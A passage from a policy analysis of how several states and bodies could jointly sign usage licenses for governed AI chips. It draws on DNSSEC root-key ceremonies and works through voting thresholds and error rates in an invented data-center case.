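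Separate signatures also help an outsider who trusts only A, because the outsider can check the license for A's signature. A threshold signature shows only that two of the three agreed, and those two could be B and C.

Neither method reliably shows who refused. A license with signatures from A and B may lack C's because C objected or because nobody needed to ask C.

Anonymity might let a small state sign more freely, because its powerful neighbor couldn't find out. A chip that checks only one signature can also be simpler, which matters in Petrie's 2025 design, where each of thousands of circuits checks licenses for itself. This doesn't reduce the approvers' work, because two of them still have to take part each time.

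Creating a threshold key requires its own witnesses, because a party that generates the whole key and hands out the shares can keep a copy and sign alone. Cryptographers have methods for generating the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place, and rival states would have to insist on one of these. Even then, evidence of who signed matters more to rivals than simplicity does, since each one's main worry is a secret deal between the other two, and only separate signatures would provide that evidence.

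### Custody and the internet's root key

Each approver also has to guard its own signing key. Anyone who stole the key could cast the approver's vote, and an approver that lost its key could never vote again. Petrie recommends tamper-resistant hardware, encrypted backups in several places, and requiring a quorum of people to use the key. The internet has used a similar system since 2010.

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and these signatures chain back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA function. Software around the world stores the matching public key, much as governed chips would store the approvers' keys.

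ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Staff use the key only in formal ceremonies, in which volunteers from the internet's technical community take part. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven cryptographic officers for each site and seven people who hold shares for recovering the key. These 21 people come from 17 countries, and another 12 serve as backups. At least three officers attend each ceremony, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, one of the officers.

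Each site in effect has a 3-of-7 voting rule. Five officers could stop a ceremony at one site by staying away, but it would take ten to stop both.

The system also separates the people who ask for signatures from the people who control the key. Verisign, a US company that helps run the root, prepares the file of keys a month or two before the signing, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. Nobody directly affiliated with Verisign or ICANN can be a community representative. External auditors attend the signing, cameras record everything, and IANA publishes the scripts and audit logs.

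A government could guard its signing key in the same way and invite foreign witnesses, who would at least learn how many licenses it signed in the room. But the ceremonies are a precedent for protecting one voter's key, not for rivals sharing control. Both sites are in the United States, and ICANN's staff run the proceedings. The officers approve a routine operation, whereas an approver of usage licenses would sometimes have to refuse. If all seven of its officers worked for the same government, they would probably refuse or agree together.

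The ceremonies also happen too rarely for short licenses. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the one on 16 July 2025 covered the last quarter of that year, which left 11 weeks to repeat it if something went wrong. If approvers signed usage licenses on that schedule, an owner could keep running its chips for up to 24 weeks after the approvers changed their minds.

The root key avoids this by signing only working keys, which Verisign uses for three months to sign the actual records. An approver could likewise authorize a working key every quarter and let a computer sign weekly licenses with it. Whoever ran that computer would cast the approver's vote until the next ceremony.

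### Secret and conflicting licenses

An approver can guard its key well and still use it to sign something it wants to hide. It might help another approver to license chips that their host has reported missing, or extend an old ruleset after agreeing to a new one. To prevent conflicting signatures, Aarne and Petrie propose a guarantee processor that would hold the approver's key, put a serial number or time stamp on every update or extension, and keep track of them.

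The same device could number usage licenses. Suppose inspectors have seen A's licenses 1 to 43, except for number 42. The gap proves that A signed something it hasn't shown them, but not what it signed. They also can't tell from the files whether A has already signed number 44. They would have to ask the device for its current count, and the device would have to sign the answer together with a new random number, so that A couldn't pass off an old reply as current.

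This works only if a single device holds A's key. Two copies would keep separate counts, and both could issue a number 42. As with the vendor's firmware key, evidence that A did *not* sign something has to cover every device that holds the key. Allowing only one device conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep several backups. One solution would be to give each backup device its own key and count, and have the chip treat all of A's keys as a single voter.

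Fortunately, inspectors don't need this evidence from every approver. Evidence from a blocking share, n − k + 1, is enough to rule out a secret license. An approver that is sure of its own key needs evidence from only n − k of the others:

| Rule | Approvers that must prove they didn't sign | Others that A must check, if A trusts its own key |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0 |

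A higher threshold therefore makes secret licenses easier to rule out, as well as harder to issue.

Governed chips could also require each license to come with a signed receipt from a public log. Web browsers such as Chrome reject new website certificates that lack such receipts, which makes a secret certificate much less useful. As with a receipt from the host, this requirement would give whoever ran the log a veto, so the approvers would need several independent logs and a rule that a receipt from any of them was enough.

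Until someone works out the details of the numbering device, proof that no secret license exists will rest mainly on witnesses, recordings and audits, as it does for the root key.

### Replacing a voter or retiring a key

If a new state, D, takes over C's seat, the order of the changes affects who controls the chips in the meantime.

| Method | Rule during the change | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
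| Add D, then remove C | 2-of-4 | C and D can approve without A or B |
| Remove C, then add D | 2-of-2 | A and B each have a veto |
| Swap C for D in one update | 2-of-3 | Nobody, but C keeps its vote on chips that haven't updated |

The single swap is the best of these. A and B can shorten the overlap by signing licenses only for chips that have installed the update. Removing C must not require C's signature, or C could block its own removal.

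Replacing a voter's key is a different problem, because the voter stays the same. The internet's root key was replaced in October 2026. According to DNS-OARC, the procedure begins when the current key signs a set of keys that includes the new one. ICANN published the new key in January 2025, and software that updates automatically had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had adopted the new key.

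The switch took place on 11 October 2026 as planned. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds that ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected and would revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Wessels and Arends recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that an earlier replacement took a year longer than planned.

ICANN's old and new keys both belong to ICANN, so software can safely trust them at the same time. On a governed chip, C's old and new keys could count as two votes during the overlap, which would let C alone approve a license under a 2-of-3 rule. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode counts each named signer only once. If the chip listed both of C's keys under one name, C could use either and still have one vote.

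If a thief has C's key, the chips can't safely accept a new key signed with it, because the thief could sign one too. Before assembly, C could create a spare key, store it elsewhere, and have its public half put on the chips. C could then retire the stolen key by signing a notice with the spare, without giving A or B another vote. A chip owner working with the thief might not deliver the notice. But under a 2-of-3 rule, any license the thief signed would also need a signature from A or B, who could refuse to sign for chips that hadn't processed the notice. Under a 1-of-3 rule, the thief could license those chips without them.

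Threshold signatures allow one voter to replace another without any change to the chips. If D replaced C, then A, B and D would create new shares of the same signing key, and A, B and C should then delete their old shares. But if A secretly kept its old share, A and C could still sign together. Even if A had deleted its share, it would find that very hard to prove.

Chips with wired-in keys have fewer options after a key theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that a theft affects only one batch, but the chips in that batch would keep the stolen key for life. Spare keys would have to go into the design from the start.

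Approvers may need to replace keys even when nobody has stolen them. Wessels and Arends describe how ICANN abandoned a root key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware that held it was losing support, and had to generate another on devices from a new vendor.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates most of the parts separately in his April 2026 survey. His grades correspond to technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in use.

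| Part | Ansari's grade | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | 7–9 |
| Chip registry | Near-term | 4–6 |
| License checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term | 4–6 |
| License checks that resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Guarantee processors that verify claims | Requires R&D | 2–3 |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | 1 |

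Ansari gives the lowest grade to the part that this voting scheme depends on most. The grade covers the whole arrangement, which had no prototype to test. It seems a little harsh on the cryptography, since software can count valid signatures in a few lines and the root-key ceremonies have used a quorum for 16 years. *Resourced Authority*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, more optimistically described hardware mechanisms as a working basis for self-enforcing licenses. Ansari's survey is the better guide to what engineers have built.

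Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype of their flexible guarantees, and it measures a chip's power use. They estimate that adapting existing methods to make a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that an open design for the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. They estimate that a full outside program would cost $10 million to $100 million. Four security devices on sale in 2025 had the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody had publicly broken them. None is an AI accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well the devices would withstand attacks by a state.

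Petrie's 2025 paper supports its design with circuit-size estimates and an analysis of threats. Its main assumed opponent is a secret private group, perhaps with $1 billion, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that possesses the chips as the more ambitious case, but that would be the normal case under a treaty between rivals.

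## One data center under five voting rules

The choice of voting rule matters most when the approvers disagree, so this section compares five rules by applying each one to the same disagreements in an invented case. A vendor based in the exporting state has sold 100,000 governed chips to a data center in a third country, the host. An international agency also has a signing key, and the approvers vote on the whole site every 30 days.

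The size and terms of this case are close to real policy. A draft US rule, withdrawn in March 2026, would have called for assurances from the buyer's government for an order of 100,000 chips. The Indian Express reports that Saudi Arabia had already had to give such assurances. The host in this case has promised to respect the limit that the November 2026 US rule sets for companies from arms-embargoed countries, equivalent to about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in such a country, so renting to a local subsidiary wouldn't get around it. The host could break its promise by renting less than 1% of its chips to these companies.

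The five rules are:

- exporter alone: only the exporting state signs;
- exporter and host: both must sign;
- 2-of-4: any two of the vendor, the exporter, the host and the agency;
- 3-of-4: any three of them;
- host plus two: the host and any two of the others.

### Four disputes

Suppose the approvers face four situations, one at a time:

- Breach, no support: the host has let a barred company rent 5,000 chips, and nobody else will sign the renewal.
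- Breach, agency support: the host has done the same, but its allies control the agency's board and the agency signs.
- Trade dispute: the host has kept its promise. The exporter withholds its signature to win a trade concession, the vendor follows, and the agency signs.
- Host's objection: the host wants the site closed because its owner broke local law. The exporter and the vendor sign anyway, and the agency abstains.

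| Situation | Who signs | Exporter alone | Exporter and host | 2-of-4 | 3-of-4 | Host plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, no support | Host | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Breach, agency support | Host, agency | Stop | Stop | Run | Stop | Stop |
| Trade dispute | Host, agency | Stop | Stop | Run | Stop | Stop |
| Host's objection | Exporter, vendor | Run | Stop | Run | Stop | Stop |

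"Stop" means the chips halt when their current licenses run out, or fall back to a baseline ruleset if they have one. "Run" means only that the licenses stay valid. The host could still cut the power in the last situation.

The 2-of-4 rule is the only one that protects the host from the exporter's pressure, but it is also the only one that lets the host and the agency renew the license after a breach. It can't provide that protection without also allowing renewal after a breach, because the same two bodies sign in both cases and the chips can't check why. The protection also fails if the agency's board is deadlocked during the trade dispute, because the host then has only one signature and the chips stop.

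An independent vendor could sign for the honest host in the trade dispute and refuse after the breach, and the 3-of-4 and host-plus-two rules would then produce the right result in both cases. Either rule can distinguish abuse by the exporter from a breach by the host only if the vendor and the agency are both willing to sign against the exporter's wishes and at least one of them refuses after a breach.

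Something close to the trade dispute has already happened with chip design software, which engineers use to lay out new processors. The United States cut off sales to China in late May 2025, partly in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earth exports (Liu, *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks*). The three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, began restoring access on 2 July (Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software*, 2025). Siemens is based in Germany, so a vendor may follow the exporting state's restrictions even when it is based elsewhere.

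That cut-off lasted about five weeks. If the exporter in the invented case withheld signatures for 35 days, 30-day licenses would leave the chips idle for between five and 35 days, depending on when the last renewal was. With 90-day licenses, the dispute would have a 61% chance of ending before any chip stopped. The exporter could also seek a concession unrelated to minerals. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both agreed to invest in the United States as part of their chip deals, and that the department had discussed making this approach formal.

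### Honest mistakes

Approvers can also get a request wrong without any dispute. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees that approve a project if at least k of their n members vote for it. A higher k always reduces approvals of bad projects and increases rejections of good ones.

Suppose each approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. For a bad request under the 3-of-4 rule:

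1. Exactly three approvers can be wrong in four ways, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9, which gives 0.0036.
2. All four are wrong with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.
3. The rule therefore approves 0.37% of bad requests.

For a good request, the probability that exactly three of the four approve is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.2916, and the probability that all four approve is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The rule therefore approves 94.77% of good requests and refuses 5.23%.

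The 2-of-4 rule reverses the 3-of-4 figures, approving 5.23% of bad requests and refusing 0.37% of good ones. Under 2-of-4, two mistaken votes are enough to approve a bad request, while refusing a good one takes three. Under 3-of-4, these two numbers are swapped.

Host plus two approves even fewer bad requests, 0.28%, because the host (10%) and at least two of the other three (2.8%) must all be wrong. But it refuses 12.52% of good ones. Compared with 3-of-4, requiring the host's approval prevents nine wrongful approvals per 10,000 bad requests and adds 729 wrongful refusals per 10,000 good ones. The requirement does little for accuracy, so a host would want it for the veto.

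### When voters move together

If the vendor always copies the exporter, a license under 3-of-4 needs approval from the exporter and from the host, the agency or both. A bad request passes with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.019, or 1.9%. A good one passes with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.891, so the rule rejects 10.9% of good requests.

Under 2-of-4, the exporter's approval is enough, and the host and the agency can also approve together without it. The four-member committee approves 10.9% of bad requests (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²), slightly more than the exporter would alone, and refuses 1.9% of good ones (0.1 × (1 − 0.9²)).

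The host probably won't judge its own data center impartially either, so the last column of the table assumes that the host signs every request, good or bad. Each cell gives the share of bad requests approved, then the share of good requests refused.

| Rule | All independent | Vendor copies exporter | Vendor copies exporter, host always signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter alone | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
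| Exporter and host | 1% / 19% | 1% / 19% | 10% / 10% |
| 2-of-4 | 5.23% / 0.37% | 10.9% / 1.9% | 19% / 1% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.37% / 5.23% | 1.9% / 10.9% | 10% / 10% |
| Host plus two | 0.28% / 12.52% | 1% / 19% | 10% / 10% |

When the vendor copies the exporter, the host-plus-two rule gives the same results as the exporter-and-host rule, so the agency's vote never matters. When the host also signs everything, four of the five rules let the exporter decide alone. An independent vendor would make a large difference. Even with the host still signing everything, the 3-of-4 rule would then approve 2.8% of bad requests and refuse 2.8% of good ones.

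A real vendor would probably copy the exporter only some of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models each voter as following an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise relying on its own judgment. If the vendor followed the exporter half the time, the error rates would be halfway between those in the first two columns, so the 3-of-4 rule would approve about 1.1% of bad requests and refuse about 8.1% of good ones.

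Partial copying may be hard to detect in a voting record. Karge shows that if two voters each follow the same outside leader with probability π, and all three are equally reliable, the correlation between the two voters' votes is π². So if the exporter and the agency's largest funder each copied the same third government half the time, the correlation would be only 0.25. An observer would also have to compare votes on requests of the same quality, because competent voters would agree on most requests even without copying.

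### Choosing between the two errors

Sah and Stiglitz compare the harms of the two errors in one ratio. The top is the share of requests that are bad, times the harm from approving one. The bottom is the share that are good, times the harm from refusing one. With four independent voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, the least harmful threshold under their formula is 2-of-4 when the ratio is between 1/81 and 1, 3-of-4 when it is between 1 and 81, and 4-of-4 when it is above 81.

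If one request in 20 is bad, a 3-of-4 rule is better than a 2-of-4 rule when a wrongful approval does more than 19 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. People who think a forbidden training run could be catastrophic will put the ratio far above 19. A host whose hospitals and banks use the data center may not put it that high, at least for routine renewals.

Unanimity becomes the best rule only when a wrongful approval is about 1,540 times as harmful as a wrongful denial. If the vendor copies the exporter, that figure drops to 171, because a 3-of-4 rule then counts the same opinion twice, and requiring all four signatures adds more protection.

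Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested a similar model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which had to approve or reject claims, calculations, code and answers. Allowing for shared errors changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases. But choosing the threshold by how harmful each type of error was, while treating the votes as independent, gave more than four fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting. Three votes from the same model were hardly better than one. These percentages won't carry over to governments, but negotiators should probably still discuss which mistake they fear more before they argue about how closely the voters are linked.

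### What the assumptions leave out

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the approvers want the same thing. Sah and Stiglitz study members who share a goal and differ only in judgment. In the trade dispute, the exporter knowingly refuses a good request, so its error rate on good requests is 100% for as long as the dispute lasts. A small average error rate doesn't reflect this, so the table of four disputes is the better guide.

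All four approvers might also rely on the vendor's records to count the chips. If a smuggler has a 5% chance of falsifying those records well enough to convince everyone, a 3-of-4 rule approves about 5.4% of bad requests instead of 0.37%, and nearly all of that increase would remain under a unanimous rule. Li and Hai show that when voters' errors have a common component, even a majority of unlimited size still makes mistakes. By their formula, if each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between the voters' underlying judgments is 0.5, the majority's error rate never falls below about 3.5%.

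If the 12 monthly renewal votes in a year are independent, an honest owner has a 48% chance of at least one wrongful refusal under 3-of-4 and about a 4% chance under 2-of-4. A dishonest owner who applies every month has a 4% chance of getting at least one license under 3-of-4 and a 48% chance under 2-of-4. But an approver that misjudges an owner in March will probably do so again in April, so the chance of a mistake in a given year would be lower than these figures, but mistakes would last longer.

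In the model, every approver has the same skill and votes on time. In practice, an agency with inspectors on site should judge requests better than a vendor working from sales records. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that judging a request in sequence saves work but takes longer, and on a governed chip a late signature counts as a refusal. An owner collecting signatures one at a time could start with the approvers most likely to agree and stop once it has enough.

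### A checklist for any proposed quorum

These questions apply to any set of approvers. Their order matters because knowing which voters are linked changes the answers about approving and blocking.

1. Which voters are not independent? Count approvers as one voter if they take orders from the same government, or if one depends on another for money or sales. Several representatives of one state are one voter.
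2. Who really holds the keys? *Resourced Authority* treats custody of the signing key as a trust assumption in its own right, whether the holder is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives. Anyone who can replace the chip's firmware alone belongs on this list too.
3. Who can approve alone? Add up the votes of each linked group and compare the total with the threshold, then check for compulsory seats. In the invented case, the exporter and vendor can approve alone under 2-of-4.
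4. Who can block alone? A linked group can do so if it holds the blocking share or a compulsory seat. The same pair can block alone under 3-of-4, and under host plus two.
5. Who signs if the exporter and the host quarrel? Write down the likely signers for a breach and for an abusive refusal. If the two lists are the same, no threshold can tell the cases apart, and the approvers need another independent voter.
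6. Where does each voter get its facts? Voters who all rely on one party's records will repeat that party's mistakes, however many of them must sign.
7. Which error does more harm, and how often will the vote take place? A refusal rate that seems acceptable for a first license may be far too high for a license that comes up for renewal every week.
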